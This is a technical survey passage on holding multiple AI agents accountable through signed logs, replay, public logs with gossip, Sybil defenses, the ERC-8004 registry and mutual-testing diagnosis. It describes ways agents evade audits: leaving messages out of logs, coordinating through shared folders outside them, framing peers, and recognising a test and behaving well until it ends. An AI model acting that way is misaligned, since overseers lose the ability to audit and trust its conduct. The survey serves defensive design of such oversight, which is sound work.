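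Confidentiality may be a bigger obstacle, since D's witnesses are competitors who would read its log. PeerReview can substitute a hash for any part of a message that the replayed software never examines, so the witnesses needn't see a customer's purchases, but they must still see whatever the consent check reads. Backes, Druschel and colleagues (2009), in *CSAR*, considered having the agent prove in zero knowledge that its log is valid, but rejected this because it would take too much computation for nearly all applications. Such proofs have since become much faster.

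### Replaying agents that use language models

PeerReview treats any difference between the replay and the log as proof of a fault, which is safe only if correct software always gives the same output for the same input. If D runs on a language model, B could replay D's log honestly, get a different answer, and expose D although D did nothing wrong. PeerReview would then no longer protect agents against false accusations.

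The simplest repair is to leave the model out of the replay, since PeerReview lets designers choose which part of an agent the witnesses check. Designers could treat every model answer as an input that D logged, and witnesses would replay only the ordinary program around the model, such as the gate that looks for a consent form. Witnesses could then check the gate's decisions, but D could still log an answer that no model produced.

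To check the model as well, D has to log the random seed and a hash of the weights, and the witnesses need the same weights and the same order of arithmetic operations. Logging the seed creates another problem, because anyone who knows it can predict D's later random choices. Suppose B inspects a random sample of D's records every day. B's witnesses should be able to check that the sample was random, because otherwise B could deliberately skip records that show D breaking the rules. But if B reveals its seed and D is one of the witnesses, D learns which records B will inspect tomorrow. If B may pick a new seed after each audit, it can keep trying seeds until one gives a sample that leaves out those records.

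CSAR lets witnesses check B's past random numbers without letting them predict future ones. It uses the function f(x) = x³ mod n, where n is the product of two large primes known only to B. Anyone can compute f, but only B can reverse it. The agents first agree on a starting value s₀ through a joint coin toss, in which each commits to a random number before seeing the others'. B then computes s_i = f⁻¹(s_{i−1}) and uses the hash of s_i as its i-th random number. The full version also puts s_i through a hash at fixed intervals, which the security proof requires. A witness that receives s_i can verify that f(s_i) = s_{i−1}, but it can't compute s_{i+1}.

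Backes and colleagues generated each number in under 20 microseconds and verified it in under 10. In a test with a web server that charged customers by random sampling, the server's log grew by only 0.3 per cent. But B can still compute its own future numbers and could warn D privately. CSAR also does nothing about rounding differences between machines.

### Audita: from a log to a verdict

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) applies signed records and replay to teams of language-model agents and robots. Each message carries its author's signature, hashes of the earlier messages that prompted it, the effect it should have, and identifiers for the model and seed. Recipients sign receipts. At the end of each period, a recorder builds a Merkle tree from the hashes of all messages, hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single root remains. It seals the period by signing the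 root and linking it to the previous one. If someone later deletes a message, its hash remains in the tree and in any messages that cite it. The recorder runs as several copies, but it is still a designated party. The guarantees against deletion begin only once it has sealed the period.

Audita also estimates how far each agent was responsible for a harm by replaying events without certain messages. If the smallest set of messages whose removal would have prevented the harm has k members, each gets a degree of responsibility of 1/k. Suppose D and E each send out a batch of 101 records. Removing one batch would still leave the daily limit broken, so D and E each get a degree of ½. If all seven agents send a batch of 15, removing any one batch would have kept the total at 90, within the limit, so each agent gets a degree of 1. The degrees need not add up to 1. Audita calls an agent culpable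 only if its own signed conduct also broke a duty. When the only duty is a group limit, Audita may therefore find that all seven agents caused the harm but none is culpable.

Du and Chen attacked the records in simulated incidents. Forged messages failed verification, so they changed no verdicts. On an unsigned copy of the same records, Du and Chen framed an innocent agent in all 450 trials. Deletions made Audita less precise. It reported a range of possible degrees, which contained the true one in all 450 trials, and identified the author of each missing message.

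Malicious insiders with valid keys were more effective. An insider can behave unless the victim's message arrives, and if it does, cite it and do harm. This makes the victim's message a real cause of the harm. Du and Chen's insiders made a compliant agent a cause in all 600 incidents, but Audita never classified that agent as culpable.

When a team of language models failed at school mathematics problems, Audita's error in assigning responsibility was 0.159, against 0.589 for a language model that read the log and named a culprit. This comparison favours Audita, because Du and Chen computed the correct answers from the same definition of responsibility that Audita uses. On an outside benchmark of logs that nobody can replay, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent in 40.8 per cent of cases, against 41.3 to 51.1 per cent for language-model judges. But in 300 simulated accidents that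 no agent had caused, the judges always named a culprit, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer, while Audita never did.

Exact replay in Audita requires fixed model weights and a server dedicated to one replay at a time. For models that a company hosts for many customers, Audita can only estimate, from many repeated runs, how often the harm occurs with and without the message.

### Public logs and gossip

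Authenticators in PeerReview go to a few witnesses. The seven companies could also publish them in a log that anyone can read. The best-known example of such a log is Certificate Transparency. Browsers reject website certificates that are missing from its public logs, so the owner of a domain can search the logs for certificates that someone else obtained for that domain. Each log is a Merkle tree whose root the server signs. A reader with two signed roots can request a short proof that the later tree only adds entries to the earlier one.

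If G runs the seven companies' log, it could show B one version and F another, and both would pass every test that B and F can run alone. *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) calls this a split view. Readers can detect it by gossiping, or exchanging the signed roots they have received. If no append-only history fits both roots, G's two signatures prove that it equivocated, meaning it told different readers different things. A formal analysis in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) notes that roots are easy to share because readers can compare them without seeing the certificates. It also finds that gossip can identify an equivocating server but doesn't guarantee that those who monitor the log see every entry.

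*VCT* (2026) uses gossip for records of conversations with language models. A user's devices compare signed roots over an encrypted channel to check whether the server has shown them different histories. They pause conversations during the comparison so that the roots don't change.

Gossip detects split views only after the fact, and it doesn't help a reader that an attacker has cut off from all the others. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) therefore adds witnesses to the log server, which can prevent split views without talking to each other. Readers can also refuse any root that lacks enough witness signatures. According to *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015), even 1,000 colluding witnesses out of more than 3,000 could not support two histories. Among our seven agents, readers could require five signatures. Two conflicting roots would then need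 ten, so at least three agents would have to sign both. If no more than two agents are bad, at least one of those three would be honest and would refuse.

Hardware can also prevent equivocation. In *TNIC*, Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues (2025) built a network card that authenticates each outgoing message together with a counter that only goes up, so an agent can't send two different messages under the same number. They ran PeerReview on the card. This design makes the card's manufacturer a root of trust.

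### What the logs leave out

PeerReview is weakest at checking the consent rule, which concerns records sent to outside services. If D sends a record to B, B's acknowledgement ties both of them to the message. But if D sends the record to the address checker and leaves the message out of its log, no other agent holds an authenticator for it. The rest of D's log will pass every hash check and may also pass the replay. The address checker could fix this by signing receipts and sending them to D's witnesses, but it would have to join the scheme.

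A public log has a similar weakness. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) covers the case of a server that promises in writing to add an entry and never does. All readers see the same log, so they find nothing wrong when they compare their views through gossip. Someone who holds the promise has to check the log for the entry to detect the omission.

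Records from today's agents are often incomplete even without an attacker. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in all of them only the harness, the program that runs tools for the language model, wrote the record. When they made one harness omit or invent messages in 28 runs, its hash chain still verified every time, because a chain protects only what the harness wrote. Another harness, unmodified, left out tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. Careful reading is a poor substitute for a second record. Two of the three language models they tested flagged 49 per cent of altered records, and the third flagged 85 per cent but also flagged 42 per cent of unaltered ones.

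Dai and colleagues then had a separate process log all traffic between the harness and the model, along with every program started and file changed. Comparing this log with the harness's record revealed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The method assumes that whoever runs the machine is honest. D's company runs D's machine, so the other six would need a copy from someone else. The language model's provider may have copies of the model calls, and in this experiment its copies of all 708 calls matched the separate log exactly. Such copies would show what D asked the model, but not what D sent to the address checker.

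Like proofs of a model's run, logs can't establish that the inputs were true, so a consent that D's employee made up will pass every replay. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a gale during a light breeze, a false report that only data from other stations or a satellite image could expose.

Finally, agents can coordinate outside the log, for instance through a shared folder or through their owners. Du and Chen deliberately moved 31 per cent of the coordination in their simulations out of the log, which hid responsibility measuring 0.157 on their scale. In 1,200 trials, Audita wrongly cleared some agents because of the missing messages, but it never blamed an agent for more than it had done.

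## Identity: making sure that many attesters are not one

If 200 of 1,000 agents are bad and every agent joins once, four randomly chosen witnesses are all bad only 0.16 per cent of the time. If the owner of each bad agent registers ten identities, 2,000 of the 2,800 identities are bad, and that chance rises to 26 per cent. Sybil identities, which one party controls and presents as separate agents, can undermine any scheme that counts, averages or samples reports.

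Evidence that anyone can check is less vulnerable to one party controlling many accounts. G can't forge D's signature on a log, however many accounts it controls, so it can't frame D under PeerReview. But G's accounts can take the places of the witnesses who should have exposed G. The seven companies' public log has a similar weakness, because its readers accept any root with five signatures. If G secretly enrols three more agents, it controls four signatures and needs only one from an honest agent for each version of the log. It could then have A sign one history and B sign another.

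### Why strangers can't prove that they are different

A public key gives an agent a lasting name that nobody else can use, but the agent's owner can generate another key almost instantly. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, examined whether an agent can tell, from messages alone, that two names belong to different parties. The model deliberately favours the defenders, so an attack that succeeds in it will also succeed under worse conditions. It assumes that every message reaches everyone within a fixed time, that nobody can block the network, and that cryptography works.

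Without a trusted agency, B can rely only on its own tests and on agents it has already accepted. The only useful test is to demand something that one party could not do for two identities at once. For example, B can send each applicant a random number y and ask for values x and z such that the hash of x ‖ y ‖ z ends in n zero bits. The applicant has to find them by trial and error, and each extra zero doubles the expected work. B can check the answer with a single hash. B could also require applicants to store a large random file or to reply within a short time.

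These tests measure resources, which agents have in unequal amounts. If G has ρ times the resources of the weakest agent that B wants to admit, G can pass as ρ agents. B must also test everyone at the same moment, because otherwise G can solve a puzzle under one name and then reuse the same machine for any number of other names. If the test measures storage, B can catch this by repeatedly asking for new excerpts from the file, but the file would then have to fill most of every honest agent's disk permanently.

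B could save work by accepting any identity that q accepted identities vouch for. But once G and its allies hold q identities, they can vouch for as many more as they like. G can also gain extra identities if honest agents test newcomers at different times. Suppose there are 1,000 honest agents and a newcomer needs ten of them to vouch for it. G can divide the 1,000 into 100 groups of ten and pass each group's tests under a different name, gaining 100 identities with one ordinary computer. If every bad party did this, a system that can tolerate 20 per cent bad identities could tolerate only 0.2 per cent bad parties.

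Douceur concludes that agents can do without an identification authority only if they all have nearly the same resources, they all test every identity at the same time, and each identity must be vouched for by more agents than are faulty in the whole system. He considers these conditions unrealistic for large systems.

Douceur's argument concerns strangers who meet only through messages. Seven companies that have signed a contract with each other already have outside evidence that they are distinct. The authority also needn't be an auditor, since it only has to certify which participants are distinct. Designers sometimes depend on such an authority without noticing. Douceur mentions a storage system that derived each machine's name from its internet address, and so relied on the bodies that allocate addresses to prevent one machine from posing as many. A proposed privacy feature for internet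 addresses would have removed much of that protection without any change to the storage system.

### The price of a fresh start

A party can also use its identities one after another, dropping each when its record goes bad. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this with a repeated game. In each round, random pairs of players choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cooperates, that player gets −1 and the other gets 2. If neither does, both get 0. Everyone can see the history of every name. After each round, some players leave and new ones replace them.

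Full cooperation is stable when names are permanent, because players can punish a defector in the next round. But if players can change names freely, one can defect, collect 2 points, and come back as a newcomer to do it again.

Veterans can prevent this by defecting against newcomers for one round while the newcomers cooperate. If nearly everyone else is a veteran, a player who defects and changes names gains 1 point now (2 instead of 1) and loses 2 in the next round (−1 instead of 1). A player with at least an even chance of staying another round therefore gains nothing on average by defecting. But the rule also penalises honest newcomers. If 10 per cent of players are new in each round and newcomers cooperate with each other, the average payoff falls from 1 to 0.91.

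Players might avoid this loss by trusting newcomers unless a veteran misbehaved in the previous round. This works as long as nobody makes a mistake, but it is fragile once a few players are malicious or occasionally slip. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with a small, constant rate of mistakes, no equilibrium sustains substantially more cooperation than paying dues does. So distrust of newcomers is unavoidable if players can drop a bad record by taking a new name.

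Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, apply the same reasoning to AI agents whose reputation brings them business. In simplified form, cheating pays if

T > (V_old − V_new) + c + S

where T is what the agent can take at once, V_old and V_new are its future earnings with its present record and after a restart, c is the direct cost of re-entry, and S is any deposit it loses. Suppose D earns $50 a day and would need 20 days to rebuild its business under a new name, with earnings rising steadily. Restarting would cost it $500, so without a deposit, others can safely entrust it with about that much. If D can rebuild in two days by buying good reviews, the figure falls to $50. A better record gives D more to lose, but it also attracts larger jobs, which give D more to steal.

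*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal for linking an agent's identities on several blockchains, would keep penalties attached to the agent's main identity even if the agent disconnected the identity it had misbehaved under. An owner could still escape the penalties by creating a new main identity. Our seven companies can prevent this by attaching records to companies, so that any agent D's company deploys after a leak inherits D's record.

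### What each remedy counts

The main remedies limit identities by tying each one to something scarce. None of them counts independent owners directly.

| Remedy | One identity stands for | Main cost | Whom everyone trusts | How one party could still get several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission by permission | An approved member | Manual checks and slow entry | Whoever controls the member list | Deceive the people who check |
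| Credential tied to a legal person | A company or individual | Paperwork and loss of anonymity | Company registers and credential issuers | Set up shell companies |
| Proof of personhood | A human being | A check of each person | The issuer | Borrow or buy other people's credentials |
| Deposit | A sum of money | Capital that members can't use | Whoever holds the deposits and rules on forfeits | Pay several deposits |
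| Hardware-bound key | A chip | One device per identity | The chip maker | Buy more chips |

Admission by permission comes closest to ensuring that attesters are separate parties, because the people who check can ask who owns whom. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* credits Douceur with proving that only trusted certification could eliminate Sybil identities completely, but notes that he gave no method for ensuring that each party receives only one certificate. In practice, somebody has to check by hand, perhaps in person, and also find and revoke lost or stolen identities. This work is easy with seven members but expensive with 100,000.

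An agent is not a legal person, so a legal credential has to lead back to a person or company that is. Otsuka and colleagues describe a chain of signed grants from that person or company to the agent, in which each grant permits no more than the one before. They found no deployed standard for verifying such a chain over several delegations. According to figures they cite, 45.6 per cent of organisations run agents on shared keys, and only 21.9 per cent treat agents as identities in their own right. When agents share a key, they look like one agent, and B can't tell which of them signed a report.

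Friedman and Resnick proposed an early form of proof of personhood, the "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An issuer gives each person exactly one identifier per community, which doesn't reveal who the person is. A blind signature can achieve this. The person masks the identifier mathematically, the issuer signs the masked version, and the person removes the mask, leaving a valid signature on an identifier the issuer has never seen. Members can then be anonymous but can't escape a bad record. The scheme suits human communities better than fleets of agents, because a company with 500 employees might collect 500 credentials.

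Deposits and entry fees allow others to trust newcomers immediately, but Friedman and Resnick point out that fees keep out participants who would gain little from joining. Money, like other resources, is also distributed unequally, so a company with ten times as much can buy ten times as many identities. A designer can remove the benefit of holding many identities by weighting each one by its deposit, since splitting $1,000 into ten deposits of $100 leaves the total weight unchanged. But the richest company might then outvote all the others.

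Anyone with a model's weights can run many instances at once, and Otsuka and colleagues argue that nobody can ensure that an instance is unique without binding it to hardware. But one processor may host several protected virtual machines with different keys, so B would have to compare chip identifiers as well as keys. Even then, a company that wants seven votes may easily afford seven chips. Douceur observed that keys built into devices depend on the company behind them, which in effect acts as an identification authority.

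### Separate owners, same model

Suppose B, C and E belong to unrelated companies but run the same open-weight model with similar instructions. They are separate parties and can pass every check in the table. But if B misreads a consent form because of its wording, C and E probably will too. If each misreads one form in ten and they always err together, a majority vote is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, the same as asking one of them, compared with 2.8 per cent if their errors were independent.

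Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four levels of identity: the trained model, the agent with its instructions and tools, the running process, and the authority delegated by a person or company. Two deployments of the same weights have the same identity at the first level, even if they have different owners. Most defenses against Sybil attacks work at the last level, so they protect against coordinated lies by agents under common control, but not against errors that agents share because they run the same model. Two agents with the same owner but very different models may make independent errors and still coordinate their lies.

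A relying agent therefore needs to know both the owner and the model behind each report. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an agent's identity include its operator, its model or software version, its permitted tasks and evidence of its past behaviour. A hash of the weights would help B recognise exact copies, but not a slightly altered copy that makes nearly all the same mistakes.

### ERC-8004: an open registry in practice

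ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. Anyone who pays a small transaction fee can take part. An identity registry lists the agents, a reputation registry holds feedback about them, and a validation registry is meant to hold independent checks of their work. The identity and reputation registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026.

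*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, with 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 feedback records.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
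| Median cost of a feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

At these prices, 1,000 favourable reviews on Base cost about $2.70 in fees. The registry rejects reviews from an agent's registered owner or operators, but an owner can still post them from another wallet (an account controlled by its own key). One review is often enough to distort a rating, because the registry's built-in average accepts scores of almost any size. A single score of about −155,000 would reduce the most-rated agent's average, now 99.9 over 1,552 records, to zero. The standard warns against averaging over all reviewers, and users are meant to choose which ones to trust, but the services that would rate reviewers don't exist yet.

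Reviewers can attach proof that they paid for the agent's service, but hardly any do, and the registry doesn't verify the proof. On Base, only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had ever sent a payment of the relevant type to anyone.

To flag coordinated reviewers, the researchers looked up who first funded each reviewer's wallet, since a new wallet usually needs currency for transaction fees. They then traced those payments back and grouped wallets with a common source. The researchers excluded smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) as funders, but exchanges often pay out withdrawals from ordinary wallets, so the method could wrongly group two strangers who bought currency at the same exchange. It can also miss coordinated reviewers, for instance if someone funds each wallet from a different source. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a contract, which would not count as a common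 source. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. The study gives no error rate for the flags.

The percentages are therefore estimates, and the one for BNB Smart Chain concerns only about 45 wallets. But the behaviour of the largest groups supports the general finding. On that chain, 20 wallets with a common funder wrote 21,863 records, about three quarters of all its feedback, and 73 per cent of those records gave the same score, 70. Coordination doesn't prove fraud, since an honest rating service might use many wallets, but those wallets should still count as one reviewer.

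Few of the reviewers seem to be agents. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* (2026), a researcher posting as OB-David mapped feedback on Ethereum up to 9 June and found that most came from ordinary wallets and that feedback between agents was rare. About 95 per cent of agents had received no feedback. Agents can also use ordinary wallets, so some of their reviews may have gone unrecognised. OB-David acknowledges that Ethereum's high fees may make it unrepresentative. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* cites another 2026 study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, which also found many registrations but little activity.

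Registrations have since grown to 941,317, according to the analytics company ASPERN, which attributes them to 703,467 "distinct owners". But an owner on a blockchain is an address, and one company can hold any number of addresses.

An earlier Ethereum specification limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required the rated agent to authorise each reviewer with a signature, but the developers dropped both rules before the registries went live. The signature was a weak defence because an agent could approve its own Sybil identities and reject dissatisfied customers, and Sybil attacks remained possible, as noted in the specification. But the limit on scores would have prevented one extreme review from outweighing 1,552 others. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends restoring fixed score ranges, requiring evidence of a real interaction, and capping the influence of each funder or verified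 identity instead of each address.

The validation registry appears not to have launched on any main network. Quicknode (2026), a blockchain infrastructure provider, listed it in April as running only on test networks. According to 0G Labs (2026), when the official code added the company's blockchain in June, the deployment included only the other two registries. Participants in the developers' discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, were still proposing changes to the validation registry. One proposal would let several validators check the same work and would grade the result partly by the number of distinct operators among them, so somebody would have to establish which validators share an operator.

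## Finding the non-compliant agents from tests they run on each other

Suppose the seven companies have confirmed that their agents have seven separate owners, and the agents start testing each other. B might ask D to run an address check on an invented customer who has not consented. D passes if it refuses. If it agrees, B reports D to the group, but D can accuse B in return. The group then has to work out from contradictory reports which agent is breaking the rule.

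Engineers faced the same problem in the 1960s with computers whose components checked each other. *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (Duarte, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2022) traces the field of system-level diagnosis to a 1967 model by Preparata, Metze and Chien, now called the PMC model.

### A ring of five

In the PMC model, every unit is either good or bad. A good unit always reports the correct result of a test, but a bad unit may report a correct or incorrect one. The syndrome is the full set of reported results, with 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure.

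Suppose five units form a ring in which each tests the next and unit 5 tests unit 1. If only unit 1 is bad, units 2, 3 and 4 report 0, unit 5 reports 1, and unit 1 may report either. The syndrome, listed in order of tester, is 0,0,0,0,1 or 1,0,0,0,1. An observer who knows that at most one unit is bad can identify unit 1 from either pattern. If unit 2 were bad, for example, unit 5 would be good and would have passed unit 1.

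If up to two units may be bad, the pattern 1,0,0,0,1 has two explanations. Either unit 1 is bad and wrongly reported unit 2 as bad, or both are bad and unit 1 happened to report correctly. Unit 1 is bad in both cases, but the observer can't tell whether unit 2 is bad too.

Diagnosis has to assume some limit on the number of bad units. Zhu (2017), in *Generalized PMC model for the hybrid diagnosis of multiprocessor systems*, points out that any set of test results is consistent with every unit being bad, because bad units may report anything.

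### Three bad agents among seven

To find up to t bad units with certainty, a system needs at least 2t + 1 units, and at least t others must test each unit. With fewer units, there could be as many bad units as good ones, and each group could pass its own members and fail the other's, so the reports wouldn't show which group was bad. With fewer testers, all of a unit's testers could be bad, and nobody could tell whether the unit was bad too.

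The two conditions are also sufficient if no two units test each other, but may not be otherwise. Suppose that A and B test each other, A also tests C, and at most one of the three is bad. If A and B accuse each other, C can't show which one is bad because it has tested neither.

Our seven agents can meet both conditions for t = 3 by forming a circle in which each tests the next three, so A tests B, C and D, and G tests A, B and C. That makes 21 tests, one for each pair of agents. Suppose D, E and F are bad, clear each other, and accuse everyone else they test.

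| Agent | Testers | Accusers | Verdict by majority of its testers | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | E, F, G | E, F | Bad | Good |
| B | F, G, A | F | Good | Good |
| C | G, A, B | None | Good | Good |
| D | A, B, C | A, B, C | Bad | Bad |
| E | B, C, D | B, C | Bad | Bad |
| F | C, D, E | C | Good | Bad |
| G | D, E, F | D, E, F | Bad | Good |

D, E and F are the only set of three or fewer bad agents that fits all 21 results, and anyone can find it by checking the 64 possible sets. A vote among each agent's testers would wrongly convict A and G and clear F. The results also fit A, B, C and G being the bad ones, so identifying D, E and F depends on assuming that no more than three agents are bad.

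*The g-good neighbor conditional diagnosability of locally exchanged twisted cubes* (Liu, Hu and Gao, 2018) gives an exact condition that helps explain why the circle always works. For any two different sets of at most t suspects, some unit outside both sets must test a unit that is in only one of them. That tester is good under both explanations, so its result rules one of them out.

Suppose that two different sets of at most three agents violated this condition. Let p be the number of agents in both sets and d the number in exactly one. Every tester of the d agents must then be in at least one of the two sets. Each of the d agents has three testers, at most p of whom are in both sets, so at least 3 − p are among the d agents themselves. The d agents therefore run at least d(3 − p) tests on each other. But there is only one test per pair, so they run at most d(d − 1)/2, which means d must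 be at least 7 − 2p. The two sets have at most six members in total, counting each shared agent twice, so d is at most 6 − 2p. These bounds contradict each other, so no such pair of sets exists.

### Compliant liars

The PMC model treats compliance and honesty as one property. It allows non-compliant agents to report anything, including the truth. But an agent that follows the consent rule and lies about its peers violates the model's assumptions.

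Suppose all seven agents comply, but E falsely accuses F. If E is good, F must be bad, and so must C and D, who cleared F. A, B and G cleared C, so they must be bad too, which makes six bad agents. If E is bad, then B, C and D, who cleared E, must also be bad, which makes four. Both exceed the limit of three, so the group learns that an assumption has failed but not which agent to blame. The agents would also have to test each other's honesty, for instance by having E examine a dummy agent they know to be non-compliant.

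### Larger groups

Finding every bad agent in a large group takes many tests. If up to 400 of 1,000 agents may be bad, each agent needs 400 testers, for a total of 400,000 tests. *Corruption Detection on Networks* (Alon, Mossel and Pemantle, 2015) showed that classifying almost all agents takes far fewer tests. If most agents are good and the test network is well connected, a fixed number of tests per agent is enough, however large the group.

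The method links two agents if each clears the other. Linked agents must be of the same type, because a good agent would not have cleared a bad one. In a well-connected network, nearly all good agents belong to one linked cluster. If this cluster contains more than half of all agents, its members must be good, and their reports can be used to classify nearly everyone else. If good agents have only a very slim majority, the answer still exists, but finding it may take exponential time.

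Mutual testing works badly in poorly connected networks. Suppose that 10,000 agents form a ring in which neighbours test each other, and 100 evenly spaced bad agents divide it into segments of 99. Each segment's only outside neighbours are bad agents, so any one segment could consist entirely of colluding bad agents without changing any report. Even an observer who knows that at least 98 per cent of the agents are good can't be certain that any particular agent is good.

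In *Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn't*, Jin, Mossel and Ramnarayan (2018) showed that it is computationally hard for an attacker to find the smallest set of agents it needs to corrupt, or even to come close, if a conjecture about networks is true. Finding one good agent takes only as many steps as there are tests, provided there are fewer than half as many bad agents as the attacker needs. But Jin et al. warn that real networks may have obvious weak spots, such as three powerful institutions that audit only each other.

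These guarantees allow for the worst possible placement of bad units. In a network of 1,024 units with ten neighbours each, the guarantee holds for up to 10 bad units, because ten bad neighbours can hide whether the unit they surround is good or bad. If every good unit has at least three good neighbours, the limit rises to 63, according to a formula that Liu and colleagues cite.

### Diagnosis without a collector

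In the original model, a central entity outside the system collects all the test results. A distributed version from 1984 removed the need for this entity by having units pass test results to each other, so that each good unit can identify the faulty ones itself. An adaptive version from the same year chose each test based on earlier results. A 1992 algorithm combined the two ideas, with the units arranged in a ring. Each unit tests the units after it in turn until it finds a good one, then copies that unit's information about the others.

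If D, E and F are bad, A tests B and stops, and B tests C and stops. C tests D, E and F and finds them bad, then tests G, finds it good, and stops. G tests A. The good agents need only seven tests, but C's findings must pass through B and A to reach G, which can take three more rounds.

Duarte and colleagues compare three layouts for detecting machines that have crashed. For 1,024 machines, assuming no false suspicions, their formulas give these figures:

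| Layout | Tests per round | Rounds until all know of a failure, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone tests everyone | 1,047,552 | 1 |
| Ring | 1,024 | 1,023 |
| Hypercube, each tests ten others | 10,240 | 10 |

The adaptive ring works even if most agents are bad, because B starts from its own tests and accepts reports only from agents that passed a test by B or by another agent B has found good. An outside customer has no test results of its own, so it still needs the bad agents to be a minority. But B's advantage depends entirely on accurate tests. If B wrongly passes D, it also copies everything D reports about the others.

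### When good testers make mistakes

Real tests miss some violations. If D leaks one record in 100, a test using ten invented customers will detect a leak only 9.6 per cent of the time. D might also recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that many honest testers may be unable to audit their neighbours accurately.

Probabilistic diagnosis replaces the question of which explanations are possible with the question of how likely each one is. For a set F of bad units and a syndrome σ,

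P(F | σ) ∝ P(F) × the product, over all tests, of P(result | F)

Consider the ring of five with the syndrome 1,0,0,0,1. Suppose each unit has a 10 per cent chance of being bad. A good tester wrongly accuses a good unit 5 per cent of the time and misses a bad one 20 per cent of the time. A bad tester makes an accusation half the time, at random.

| Bad units | P(F) | Chance of these results | Product | Probability after the tests |
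|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0656 | 0.343 | 0.0225 | 80% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.0073 | 0.181 | 0.0013 | 5% |
| None | 0.5905 | 0.0021 | 0.0013 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.0656 | 0.018 | 0.0012 | 4% |
| The other 28 sets | | | 0.0018 | 6% |

Adding up the probabilities of the sets that contain each unit gives an 89 per cent chance that unit 1 is bad and an 11 per cent chance that unit 2 is. Unit 2 had a 10 per cent chance of being bad before any tests, so unit 1's accusation barely changes that estimate.

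The method allows for testing errors but needs estimates of how often they occur. Past cases can show how often good testers err. The assumption that bad testers accuse at random is much weaker, since colluding agents will choose whatever reports help them most.

Accepting a small risk of error also reduces the number of tests. Let q be the chance that a randomly chosen tester gives the wrong result. If 20 per cent of agents are bad and always lie, and good testers err 5 per cent of the time, q is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24. The chance that at least half of k random testers are wrong is at most (4q(1 − q))^(k/2). For 1,000 agents, giving each agent 74 testers keeps the chance of any wrong majority verdict below 1 per cent. For a million agents, 117 testers each are enough. The PMC guarantee would require 200 testers per agent in the first case and 200,000 in the second. The calculation assumes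 that nobody can influence which testers are chosen and that good testers err independently, which is doubtful if they run the same model.

Liu and colleagues also describe a variant for cases where the tester doesn't know the right answer. The tester gives two units the same input and compares their outputs. B could show C and D the same consent form, and if their answers differed, B would know that at least one of them had misread it. If both misread it in the same way, B wouldn't detect the error.

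### Reaching the same verdict

B can stop sending its own records to D on its own, but removing D from the group requires more coordination. If A, B and C cut D off while E, F and G keep dealing with it, D can still get A's records through E. A bad agent can cause this kind of split by telling A that D passed its test and telling B that D failed, so that A and B diagnose from different sets of test results.

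Byzantine agreement protocols guarantee that all honest agents reach the same decision and that, if all honest agents start with the same view, they adopt it. The number of bad agents a protocol can tolerate depends on whether the agents sign their messages and whether they know how long messages can take to arrive.

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) gives the classical result that, when message delays are known and messages are unsigned, tolerating f bad agents takes at least 3f + 1 agents and f + 1 rounds of messages. Three agents therefore can't tolerate even one liar. Suppose A tells B "expel D", but C tells B that A said "keep D". B can't tell whether A sent them different messages or C is lying about what A said.

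If message delays have a known limit and agents sign their messages, C can prove what A said by showing A's signed message. Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed in 1982 that signatures allow all honest agents to receive the same statement from a sender, however many of the others are bad. Each recipient adds its signature and passes the statement on, and in round r the agents accept only statements with r different signatures. With up to f bad agents, any statement accepted after f + 1 rounds has at least one honest signature, and that signer has already passed it to everyone. If an agent signs two conflicting reports, all honest agents see both and can discard them. Our seven agents can share all 21 test results this way and apply the same rule to them, so three bad agents can't make the honest ones reach different conclusions. If the agents vote on their own opinions instead, they need an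 honest majority, which requires at least 2f + 1 agents.

When message delays are uncertain and up to f of n agents may be non-compliant, the others can wait for only n − f replies, because the non-compliant agents may never answer. But the missing agents may be honest and slow, and f of those that replied may be non-compliant. Any two groups of n − f agents share at least n − 2f members, and this overlap must be larger than f to be sure of containing an honest agent. So n must be at least 3f + 1, even if agents sign their messages. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) confirms that this is the exact limit when delays are uncertain but eventually bounded. If delays are never bounded, no deterministic procedure can guarantee a decision when even one agent may crash, because the others can't distinguish a crashed agent from a slow one.

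| Task | Agents needed for f bad ones | Bad agents tolerated among seven |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with perfect tests | 2f + 1 | 3 |
| Voting, known delays, no signatures | 3f + 1 | 2 |
| Voting, known delays, signatures | 2f + 1 | 3 |
| Voting, uncertain delays | 3f + 1 | 2 |

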